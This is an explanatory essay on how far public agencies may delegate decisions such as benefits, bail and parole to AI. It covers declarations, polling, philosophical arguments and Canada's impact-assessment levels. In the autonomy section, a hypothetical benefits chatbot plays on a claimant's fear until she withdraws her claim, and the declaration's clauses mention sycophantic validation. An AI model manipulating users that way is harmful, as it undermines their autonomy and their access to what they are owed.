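# Human agency in AI design: limits on delegating decisions to machines

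## What the principle of human agency asks

The principle of human agency in AI design is that people should decide whether and how to delegate decisions to machines, and should remain able to understand, overrule and take back what they delegate. Researchers, governments and campaigners have written versions of it into guidelines since at least 2017, usually in a sentence or two. Applying it is harder, because even a single decision has several parts that a person might keep control of.

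Suppose a woman with a back injury claims disability benefit from a public agency. Software reads her medical records, compares them with the eligibility rules and outputs either "pay" or "refuse". The agency could have a caseworker read the file and make the decision, perhaps with the help of the software's summary. It could instead let the software decide but keep the power to overrule it, with a caseworker reviewing the refusals that claimants dispute. Or people could set only the rules, with legislators deciding what counts as a disability and how much evidence a claimant must supply, and leave every individual case to the software.

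Keeping one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, a caseworker might decide every claim by hand but have no say in the criteria she applies, which a model derived from past awards.

Human agency is a person's or group's capacity to form aims and make choices that shape what happens to them. The claimant exercises it when she applies, picks her evidence and disputes a refusal. Voters exercise it when they change the eligibility rules. A design can increase one party's agency without increasing another's. For example, giving caseworkers wide discretion increases their agency, but may or may not increase the claimant's.

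Autonomy is governing oneself by one's own values and reasons. The claimant could have every procedural option open to her and still lose autonomy if a chatbot on the agency's website played on her fear of looking like a fraud until she withdrew. Engineers use the same word for a property of machines. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency in any system as a profile of seven capacities, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning. The seventh is autonomy, which means exercising the other six more or less without outside control. A benefits system could score high on all seven while the people who depend on it govern less and less of their own lives.

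Delegation means giving a system authority to make or carry out a decision on someone's behalf. As Chai and Railton describe it, a person usually supplies the end goal and some constraints, and the system works out the means. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination and leaves the route to the car. The goal and the means are harder to separate in benefit claims. If the goal is to pay everyone who qualifies, whoever decides whether pain that comes and goes counts as a disability also partly decides what that goal is.

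Human review means that a person examines a decision that a system has proposed or made and has the power to change it. A caseworker who can read the software's refusals but cannot alter them is not providing human review. Some statutes give people a right to this review.

### Control over a system and authority over a decision

People discussing "human control" often confuse two kinds of power. Control over a system means understanding how it works, directing what it does and being able to stop it. Authority over a decision means having the right to settle a particular matter, such as whether a claimant gets her money.

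An engineer at the firm that built the benefits software may have almost complete control over it. She can trace why the model gave one claim a low score, retrain the model, or switch it off the same day. But she has no authority over the claim. No law lets her award anyone a benefit, and switching the system off would leave the claim undecided. An appeals judge has the authority to order the agency to pay, even if he has never seen the code, but he cannot alter the software, so the same model will score later claims.

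An off-switch protects people when a system malfunctions, but does little for someone wrongly refused by a system that is working properly. Reviewing individual cases corrects particular wrongs but leaves their cause in place. Which power people can realistically keep depends partly on how quickly a decision must be made. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless vehicle has to avoid a collision in a split second, too fast to consult a human controller. Nobody can have authority over each swerve, but people can keep control of the car by setting its limits beforehand, testing it and withdrawing it from the road. A benefit claim takes weeks, so lack of time is no excuse for giving up authority over the decision.

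### Earlier statements of the principle

The most common wording of the principle comes from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, where more than 100 technology figures wrote 23 principles for AI. One was that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, convened the conference. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Stephen Hawking were among those who signed or endorsed the principles.

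Two years later, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group made respect for autonomy the first of four ethical principles in its guidelines for trustworthy AI, and listed human agency and oversight first among its practical requirements. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation came closer to naming decisions that machines should not make, advising that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is a treaty, so it has more legal force than the earlier texts. States that ratify it must respect human dignity and individual autonomy in their dealings with AI. But its language is more general, and it would give little specific help to an official deciding whether to automate disability claims.

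### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute returned to the subject with different participants. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five headings, which cover human control of AI, the concentration of power, human experience (chiefly childhood, family and community), personal agency and liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Hardin (2026) reports in the institute's 4 March announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, that participants wrote the text over several in-person workshops and finished it after a ratification meeting in New Orleans.

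*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), published in The Verge, reports that about 90 people attended the meeting and that the list of names remains private. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the institute, invited the participants, who included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organisers. Nobody from the AI industry was invited. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because corporate interests had dominated earlier events through their size and funding. Even the least popular position won the approval of 94% of attendees. That figure is less striking because the organisers had left out the people most likely to object, who would also have to build the overrides and could have said what they cost.

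The declaration's website counts 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations, but the published list repeats some names, so the true totals are probably a little lower. The signatories are unusually varied. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Signing commits them to less than the full text. In the PDF edition of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a line above the principles says that the signatories agree with their "spirit". The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour body, used the same word in a supplementary statement, adding that nobody should treat the adoption of AI as inevitable and that workers must help shape it.

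Industry has since moved closer to the declaration. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, is now a signatory, and his unit released a 15,000-word Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*, Microsoft holds that AI models should have no legal personhood and that developers should not engineer them to escape human control. The code is still a draft and will guide the company's model work only from 2027. Major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House remain hostile to the institute that sponsors the declaration. They complain that its "doomerism" will slow innovation and cede ground to China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

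The declaration's key sentence on delegation is "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems." This is the Asilomar principle without the closing phrase about human-chosen objectives. It would allow an agency to knowingly hand every benefit claim to software, so long as people kept the authority and capacity to understand, guide, forbid and override it, which a second principle requires. The sentence also leaves open which humans should choose. They could be the minister, the agency's managers or the claimant, who may well disagree. Subsidiarity, the idea that decisions belong to the smallest community able to make them well, would be one way to choose among them, but the declaration does not adopt a general rule. It does call for democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life. That fits the choice to automate a welfare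 system, but has little bearing on who decides one woman's claim.

Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) had already set out a stricter rule. Its first principle includes the sentence "Decisions that deeply affect people's lives must always remain in human hands." Under this rule, a human must make such decisions however competent the system is, and a decision about a disability benefit is plausibly one of them. The rule is hard to apply because nearly everything a welfare agency does affects someone deeply, and it is unclear whether a decision is "in human hands" if a caseworker can merely overrule the system. The stricter rule also needs a justification, such as the argument about mercy in a papal encyclical.

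Three other clauses in the Pro-Human declaration concern what AI does to people, regardless of who makes the decisions. The liberty clause flatly prohibits AI from curtailing individual liberty, freedom of speech, religious practice or association. Under the addiction clause, AI should not cause compulsive use "through manipulation, sycophantic validation, or attachment formation", where sycophantic validation means flattering or agreeing with users to keep them coming back. The enfeeblement clause calls for systems that empower their users and do not enfeeble them. None of the three clauses includes a threshold or a test. To comply with the enfeeblement clause, a developer would have to decide what users should still be able to do unaided, after how many months, and compared with whom.

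### What the sponsor's poll can show

The Future of Life Institute also worked with Tavern Research to survey voters about the principles. Its *New Poll* (2026) gives the results of the online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. The pollsters weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and performance on attention checks, which included questions about fictional politicians.

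Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the institute's paraphrase, one statement described AI that serves people and does not replace them, with humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. The other described fast progress without heavy rules, where safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. The first was chosen by 80% of respondents, including 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters, and the second by 10%. On the pair closest to the delegation principle, 77% preferred AI under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop the system, while 11% preferred giving AI more independence to gain speed and scale. When asked about single principles, 85% agreed that people should have the right and the ability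 to understand, steer, limit and overrule AI systems, and 74% agreed that AI should not cause addiction.

The direction of opinion is hardly in doubt, because the gap is 70 points and the reported margin of error is only ±4.7 points. That margin is about what a simple random sample of 435 people would give, presumably because of the weighting.

The poll is much weaker evidence about any particular decision. The winning statement bundled at least five policies, and a respondent who cared only about protecting children had reason to pick it. People also tend to say yes when asked whether they agree with an appealing sentence. Most importantly, neither of the two broad statements, as the institute summarises them, included any drawback of human control. Agencies have to make such trade-offs, but respondents did not have to say whether they would wait another four months for a benefit so that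 a person could decide it, or accept more mistakes in return for a human decision-maker.

### Two things that "autonomy" can mean

Carina Prunkl, a philosopher at Oxford, identified a problem with guidelines of this sort before the coalition met. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) compared policy documents from organisations that all promise to protect autonomy and found that they mean different things by it. For the EU expert group, it meant no "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation". The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, wrote of a "capacity for human determination". Other bodies wanted control over autonomous systems and knowledge about them, or the protection of human decision-making power, and some never defined the word. Prunkl (2022) first made the argument in January 2022, in an earlier version with the same title.

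Prunkl explains the confusion by dividing autonomy into two parts. The first is authenticity, which means that a person's beliefs, values, motivations and reasons are her own and did not come from manipulation or some other distorting influence. The second is the ability to act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options. Prunkl calls this ability "agency", a narrower use of the word than the capacity to form aims and make choices. Manipulation and deception damage authenticity, and so does the slow process in which people come to want whatever a recommendation system keeps offering them. Biased software that shuts people out of health care damages the ability to act, as do surveillance, paternalism and the loss of competence that may follow when people routinely hand decisions over.

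The remedies also differ. In Prunkl's example, rules against fraudulent online manipulation do not give the passenger of a driverless car authority over its functions. The benefits agency could give the claimant a full right of appeal and still run the chatbot that frightens her out of appealing. It could also remove the chatbot, leaving her with honest information but no way to appeal.

The clauses of the 2026 declaration divide in the same way. The clause on addiction mostly protects authenticity. The clauses on liberty and enfeeblement protect the ability to act, since the option to decide is of little use to a person who has lost the competence to do so. A developer could satisfy any one of these clauses and fail the others.

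They also call for different evidence. For the ability to act, Prunkl wants policy makers to list the freedoms, opportunities and decisions that a system could affect, state any trade-offs between them openly, and inform citizens. Authenticity is harder to check from outside. She draws on the philosopher John Christman, for whom a decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. So watching what users do cannot settle whether a system manipulates them. Somebody has to give them the chance to reflect and then ask whether they endorse what they chose. Even that can fail, because an influence that has lasted long enough may also shape the reflection. The benefits agency could still find the claimants who withdrew after talking to the chatbot, explain to them how it works, and ask whether they still think withdrawing was the right decision.

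## Reasons to keep a decision in human hands and reasons to delegate it

The Luxembourg Declaration would keep every decision that deeply affects people's lives in human hands. A human would have to make these reserved decisions even if a machine would make them better, so the rule needs a reason that holds however good the machine is. Many common complaints about automation do not meet that standard. For example, if the only objection to automating disability claims is that the software gets too many wrong, the objection no longer applies once the software makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers.

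People who want to keep a decision in human hands usually give one of five reasons: machines make mistakes that people would not, someone must answer for the outcome, the state owes people a judge capable of mercy, choosing is valuable in itself, and a people must govern itself. One way to test these reasons is to ask whether they would still count if a machine made the decision better than any human, by a measure both sides accept. The argument about mistakes would no longer count. The other four mostly would, though they often justify something weaker than a ban on delegation.

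### Weizenbaum's claim

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised this question in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He had earlier written ELIZA, a program that imitated a conversation with a psychologist. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, took the book's central claim to be that it is immoral to give computers work that "ought to be done only by humans". Weizenbaum objected to the use of AI in some situations and was not claiming that it would never work, as a University of St Andrews lecture, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, points out.

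Joseph Weizenbaum's argument starts from a distinction between deciding and choosing, according to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Deciding is a kind of calculation that somebody could eventually program, while choosing depends on judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. He argued that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. He thought this would remain true of very intelligent machines, because their intelligence would be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joseph Weizenbaum*).

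Weizenbaum's argument has two weak points. His "always" covers every possible computer, but his evidence came from the computers of the 1970s. The word "important" is also too vague to be much help to an official choosing which decisions to delegate.

He also worried about what computers do to the people who use them. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him as saying that computers reinforced pressures that were already giving man "an ever more mechanistic image of himself". The St Andrews lecture recalls his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed laying landmines on a large scale as a technical alternative. The same thing can happen when people compare judges with software by counting errors, because someone has already assumed that errors are what matters.

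### Mistakes by machines and by people

According to the argument from error, a person should make the decision because machines sometimes make mistakes that any attentive person would notice, and nobody should lose a home or their liberty through such a mistake. The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects this argument, but in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) he retells a good example for its supporters from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into the result.

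People also make serious mistakes, and bail is the best-known case. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* because a judge's choice between jail and release depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. They trained an algorithm to make that prediction from past cases and compared its choices with the judges'. The comparison is difficult because the records show what defendants did only if a judge released them. If the algorithm would have released a man whom the judge jailed, nobody knows how he would have behaved.

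The researchers partly solved this problem by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so the people lenient judges released provide some evidence about the people strict judges jailed. The comparison also has to hold the jailing rate or the crime rate fixed, because otherwise a judge who prefers to release more people would look like a bad predictor.

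In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) applies the reduction in jailing to New York City, where about 50,000 people spend time in jail each year, and calculates that some 20,000 of them could stay out with no rise in missed court dates. It also suggests that the judges give too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's prior record.

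Judges are also inconsistent. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the bail study, writes elsewhere that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge treats cases differently from day to day. Huq gives the example of the federal sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. After the US Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. A defendant whose sentence depends on which judge was available can reasonably object to human discretion.

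The bail results have limits. They come from a simulation, and the percentages are the most that the policy could achieve. Judges may also have aims that the algorithm does not predict, such as avoiding violent crime in particular, although the researchers tried to allow for this. The hardest problem to solve is missing outcomes. As *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) explains, detained defendants always appear in court, so their records cannot show whether they would have turned up if released. Researchers can therefore compare the algorithm's answer with the judge's, but not with what the defendant would have done. Near-random assignment of cases to judges reduces this problem without removing it, because if every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar defendants who were released.

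Evidence from real courtrooms is less favourable to machines. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which judges received a risk tool's recommendations in only some cases. The recommendations did not make the judges' cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model gave worse results. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI advice has so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

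Some of the disagreement comes from differences between data sets. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. They got the same result on the original data, but on three other data sets the algorithms were more accurate than people. The gap was especially large when participants did not get immediate feedback on each prediction, which judges seldom get either.

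The argument from error depends on the tool, so it could succeed in one courthouse and fail in the next, and it weakens as tools improve. Its defenders can reply that the kind of error matters as well as the number. A careless judge harms the people in her courtroom, while a faulty program can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices. That is a good reason to test software thoroughly and introduce it slowly. But a machine that did decide better than any human would have passed those tests, and the argument would give no reason to keep it from deciding.

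### Huq's case against a general right

European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Huq concludes that nothing justifies a general right to a human decision. His argument is limited to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and with enough past data to support good predictions, such as those on welfare claims and bail. It excludes many of the questions that courts settle at trial.

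His main point is that people should judge a system by all the mistakes it makes, and the Taylor story draws attention to only one. If everyone the software refused could ask for a human decision, some Catherine Taylors would get the help they deserved. But some people Huq calls "Elizabeth Taylors", whose claims the software had correctly refused, would persuade a human to help them too. Housing that goes to them is not available to someone who needs it more. In bail decisions, the equivalent mistake may lead to a violent crime that the court could have prevented.

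In a made-up example, 50 out of 1,000 refusals are wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of those but also overturn 40 that were right. Mistakes rise from 50 to 60, even though 30 people can truthfully say that human review saved them. Huq thinks something like this is common, and he cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made risk predictions less accurate. He also expects wealth, class and knowledge of the system to affect who appeals more than the merits of a case do.

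Huq has two further objections to a right to a human decision. Many laws specify exactly which facts count, so a claimant who tells a human about something else cannot change the correct answer. And if the software ignores a fact that does matter, the agency should fix the software for everyone, which correcting one case at a time could delay. He would replace the right with one to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the agency's tool should not rely on flawed data and should meet common standards of performance. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses the idea and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

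This is a strong argument, but it does not help Catherine Taylor much, because an audit that improves the software next year will not house her now. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. The two can work together, since challenges show auditors where to look, and Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose wider faults. His example of the undeserving appellant is a reason to design appeals carefully. It would justify abolishing them only if reviewers did more harm than good, and an agency can measure whether they do.

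Others doubt that accuracy is the right place to start. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the common argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They write that decisions about human beings involve "special emotional and moral considerations". In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees with Huq that the right has failed both to secure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. But he concludes that the law should find other ways to foster human agency, because putting a human in the loop is no longer enough. The right might survive without a single philosophical foundation, since Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights partly by analysing a problem and partly by pointing to broad political support.

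Huq also makes exceptions. He thinks machines should not decide where there is too little past data, or where nobody has a sound measure of what the decision is about. They also should not make decisions with an ethical component, now or in the foreseeable future. This last exception is large because the remaining four reasons all concern ethical questions.

### Someone must answer for the outcome

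When an official wrongs someone, the victim can demand an explanation, and the official can apologise, make amends or lose her job. A machine cannot take responsibility in any of these ways. If a machine alone makes the decision, the victim has nobody to hold to account, so a human must make the decision. Pope Leo XIV argues from both responsibility and mercy in paragraphs 102 to 105 of his 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica humanitas*.

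Accountability is a reason to keep a decision in human hands even when a machine would decide better. An excellent system will still sometimes be wrong, and someone will have to answer for the mistake. People also deserve an explanation when the system is right. A claimant whom the software correctly refuses may still want to hear why from someone with the authority to tell her.

The best reply is that people can still be held accountable for automated decisions. People choose the type of model, the training data and the facts it considers, and they go on adjusting it. Huq calls the apparent lack of reasons in machine decisions "something of an optical illusion" because people supplied the reasons earlier. An agency could name one official to approve the system and take responsibility for everything it does, as ministers already do for thousands of decisions they never see.

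That reply deals with whom to blame, but it is less satisfying for a claimant who wants to know about her own case, because the official who approved the software may know nothing about it. Adding a person whose involvement is only formal doesn't help either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have software draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if she agreed. Faster rulings would help people who are waiting for money to pay the rent, and every ruling would carry a referee's name. But five minutes is very little time to check hearing transcripts and evidence, so the referee could end up answering for a decision that she had not really made.

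### A judge capable of mercy

The argument from mercy needs no religious premise. Any general rule will be too harsh on someone, so the state owes anyone facing serious judgement a judge who could relent after considering their circumstances. To relent out of mercy, the judge must be able to care about the person's suffering or remorse. A machine cannot, so the judge must be human.

Greater accuracy does not answer this argument. A machine that applied the rules perfectly might make matters worse by removing the leniency that human officials sometimes show. A machine trained to relent whenever a merciful judge would is a harder case, because its decisions would be the same as hers. Someone who follows Weizenbaum would say that the machine had calculated a reduced sentence and that nobody had shown mercy. It is unclear how much this should matter to a prisoner who goes home either way. The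 argument also assumes that machines cannot care about anyone, and it would fail if they could.

Huq replies that mercy is a gift that nobody has a right to, so it is a poor basis for a right to a human decision. Mercy is also increasingly rare in criminal justice, and he sees no reason why its revival should begin with algorithms.

But people with no right to mercy may still have a right to ask for it. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, yet he would have good reason to object if the only reader of his petition were unable to grant one. The better part of Huq's reply is in a footnote, where he observes that officials can sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has classified someone. If so, a person who can show mercy has to be involved at some stage, though not necessarily at the start.

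Huq also questions whether human judgement is kinder in practice. An overworked official may rank people in a hurry or take a dislike to them, and the people being judged have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger. Some might find a machine less humiliating. Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. This is a good reason not to assume that human decisions are humane, but it is a weaker objection to letting people ask for a human.

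A related demand is that the state treat each person as an individual and not as a member of a statistical group. Huq points out that software can use individual evidence and that humans often generalise. He also distinguishes predictions from findings about the past, with an example about a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue. A friend believes it is blue because she walked past and saw it. Both beliefs may be reasonable, but only the friend's depends on what the screen was showing.

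If a court fined a man because nine-tenths of people like him had committed an offence, the fine would not depend on what he did, so he would have no incentive to obey the law. Group statistics are therefore a bad basis for deciding guilt, even if they are a good basis for predicting risk.

### The value of choosing, and of choosing to delegate

Some choices matter partly because of who makes them. A person's life is her own in part because she chose her work, her friends and her beliefs. If another person or a machine had chosen them for her, she might have been happier, but her life would have been less her own, and happiness does not make up for that loss. So she should make these choices herself, however well a machine would make them.

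Of the five reasons to keep a decision in human hands, the value of choosing for oneself holds up best when a machine would choose better, because it doesn't depend on the person being the better judge. A system might predict with perfect accuracy which of two people a woman would be happier marrying. She could reasonably want to hear the prediction and still think the choice was hers to make. However, this reason covers only a person's choices about her own life. It doesn't justify letting a caseworker keep deciding other people's benefits because she finds the work meaningful.

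The best reply is that people also exercise autonomy when they delegate freely, because autonomy includes deciding what deserves their attention. A woman who lets software pick her pension fund so she can spend the evening with her children is acting on her own values. A law that stopped her would impose someone else's view of which choices are worth making.

The right to choose a lawyer supports this. A defendant who hires one hands over many important decisions, but few people would say he has stopped governing himself. In a 2016 case, a plurality of the US Supreme Court called this right "fundamental". Huq interprets it as protecting a person's free choice of an agent to act for them, rather than an interest in taking part personally. Even Weizenbaum left room for people to choose differently. In a passage collected on Goodreads' *Computer Power and Human Reason Quotes*, he wrote that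 his judgements had "no moral force except on myself" and that he did not intend to tell others which tasks to take on.

The defence of free delegation applies only if the decision belongs to the person who delegates it, and if she knows roughly what she is handing over and can take it back. When a benefits agency automates its claims, the claimant has not delegated anything. Delegating the means also differs from delegating the ends. Someone who lets a machine choose her pension fund can still judge whether it served her well. If she also lets it decide what she should want from her retirement, she has much less to judge it by.

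### A people must govern itself

The last argument is about citizens as a group. People have reason to accept laws that they can help to make and change. Officials who apply a law to difficult cases also shape what it means. If machines that citizens could not influence took over that work, citizens would lose part of their power to make law. So people must keep such decisions for themselves, even if machines would make them better, because citizens governed well by machines are still not governing themselves.

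Keeping a decision in human hands can do serious harm. In 2018, as Huq recounts, the city of Flint, Michigan gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. It returned to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. Anyone who defends Flint's right to make that decision should admit that some residents probably waited longer for safe pipes because of it.

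Those who favour delegation can reply that voters may choose it and still govern themselves if they can reverse the choice. Huq sees some value in leaving decisions to human officials, because people can apply an open-ended law and let its meaning develop, whereas a machine-learning tool needs fully specified goals. But he thinks other institutions could provide the same flexibility. The argument therefore supports public control over the rules, and a real power to withdraw the system, more clearly than it supports a human decision in every case.

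### One parole decision

A man has served eight years of a twelve-year sentence for armed robbery and applies for parole. Under the law, prisoners should go free if they are unlikely to commit another serious offence. The authorities have a system that predicts reoffending of this kind more accurately than any parole board, and want to let it decide.

The argument from error does not imply a limit on delegation. Parole under this law depends on a prediction, and Huq sees no obvious objection to using population-wide evidence for predictions. For the tools that courts have tested, the argument would support human review until one of them was shown to work for prisoners like this man. This assumes that reviewers would remove more mistakes than they added.

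The value of choosing does not imply a limit on delegation either. The man would like to be free, but his release is not his choice to make, and it matters little morally whether the board members experience choosing for him. If he had a say in the procedure, he might even prefer the machine, perhaps because he expected a board to dislike him.

Because someone has to answer for the outcome, an official should examine the system's proposal, with the time and the power to change it, and give reasons under her own name. This applies to granting release as well as refusing it, because if a released man kills a shopkeeper a month later, the shopkeeper's family will want an answer from someone.

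Self-government implies a right to appeal. The legislature should decide how much risk is acceptable, since that depends on what citizens owe to prisoners and to possible victims. But no legislature can foresee every case. If a prisoner could appeal to a court that published its rulings, the law could develop in public and voters could object to the result.

Mercy implies the strictest limit, a ban on machines refusing release. If a prisoner is entitled to a judge who could relent, a person has to make the decision, and the system's prediction can only be part of the evidence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court imposed a similar limit in 2016 on due process grounds, holding that a risk score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The ban need not cover decisions to grant release, because those prisoners do not need anyone to relent.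 People who think mercy can come later would let a machine refuse release if the prisoner could appeal to a judge. In either case, some of the prisoners released by a merciful judge would reoffend, as the system had predicted, and their victims would be harmed because the judge showed mercy.

This depends on how the law defines the question. If the law also required a judgment about whether the man had shown remorse, or whether eight years was enough for what he did, the system's excellent predictions would answer only part of the question. Under Huq's own exception for ethical decisions, people would decide the rest.

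## Sorting decisions by how far they may be delegated

Settling one parole decision took several arguments. A public agency that buys new software may face dozens of decisions at once, most of them much less serious, so it needs a quicker way to identify the ones that require that much care. In one five-step procedure, the agency lists the decisions the system will affect, scores each one, gives the system a level of authority, names who can withdraw that authority, and sets a date for reassessment. The steps combine parts of several published schemes, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

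### The procedure

Listing the decisions is difficult because software often shapes a decision without formally making it. Suppose a city housing office uses software to rank 3,000 applicants for flats, and a caseworker reads only the first 20 files. The other 2,980 applicants have no chance of an offer for now, yet the office might believe that its software decides nothing because the caseworker signs every offer. Filters and default settings can have the same effect. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) explains why with a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign everything.

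The list should therefore include every ranking, filter, score, summary and default that could affect what happens to someone. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets a similar scope. It covers summaries that officers use to judge eligibility and tools that select job candidates for interviews. It excludes clerical work, such as checking that applicants have filled in every required field, and legal rules that need no judgement, such as a minimum age of 18.

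The agency then drops any use that the law bans outright and scores each remaining decision from 0 to 3 on five questions:

- How much could it affect someone's rights, or something they depend on, such as a home?
- How hard would it be to undo?
- How many people does it affect?
- How much does it depend on values that people dispute?
- How hard would it be for an affected person to notice the decision and challenge it?

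A higher score is a reason for people to keep more authority over the decision. Mercy matters more when the effects are serious or permanent, self-government matters more when people disagree about the values involved, and holding someone accountable for the outcome matters more when the decision is hard to challenge.

The questions do not cover the software's accuracy, which the agency should test separately. A poor result should reduce the system's authority, but a good result should not raise it above what the scores allow, because error is only one reason to limit delegation.

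The question about disputed values applies to the vendor's choices as well as the agency's. Companies that sell language models first train them towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. Park compared Meta's Llama model before and after this training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances justified a change. The training also changed which groups the model put first. The scenarios were invented and concerned management, but a housing office that uses a commercial model to rank applicants could likewise end up applying priorities that came from the model's training, and rewording its instructions might not remove them.

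The total score sets the level of authority, and three levels are enough for a small office. If the total is 0 to 5, the system may decide, while staff check a sample of cases and any that people dispute. From 6 to 10, the system may only propose, and a person decides. From 11 to 15, the decision is reserved, so a person makes it without a recommendation and the system may only fetch documents and do arithmetic. A decision that scores 3 for both its effect on rights and the difficulty of undoing it should be reserved whatever its total. Otherwise, a grave harm could get a low total because it affected only a few people.

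The agency should also name, by job title, the person who can withdraw the system's authority without the vendor's consent. That person will find it very hard to switch the software off if the office no longer employs anyone who can allocate flats by hand.

Finally, the agency sets a date for reassessment and lists the events that would bring it forward. Canada's scope guide, for example, requires a new assessment when a department upgrades what a system can analyse, applies it to different people or uses it for another service, but not for security patches or routine maintenance.

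### How Canada assigns levels

Canada's federal government has had rules of this kind since 2019. They apply to about 97 institutions and cover any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer has the final say. A department scores each system with a questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it must publish the results.

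If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, then determines which of four levels applies.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief, reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | The system |
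| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing, hard to reverse | A human only |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent | A human only |

The last column follows the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. That version also required the department's deputy head to approve a Level III system and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve a Level IV system. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. At the lower levels, it proposed that people take part in quality assurance and be able to override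 the system. Departments would also have to record overrides and use them to find faults. Officials should check these details against the adopted wording.

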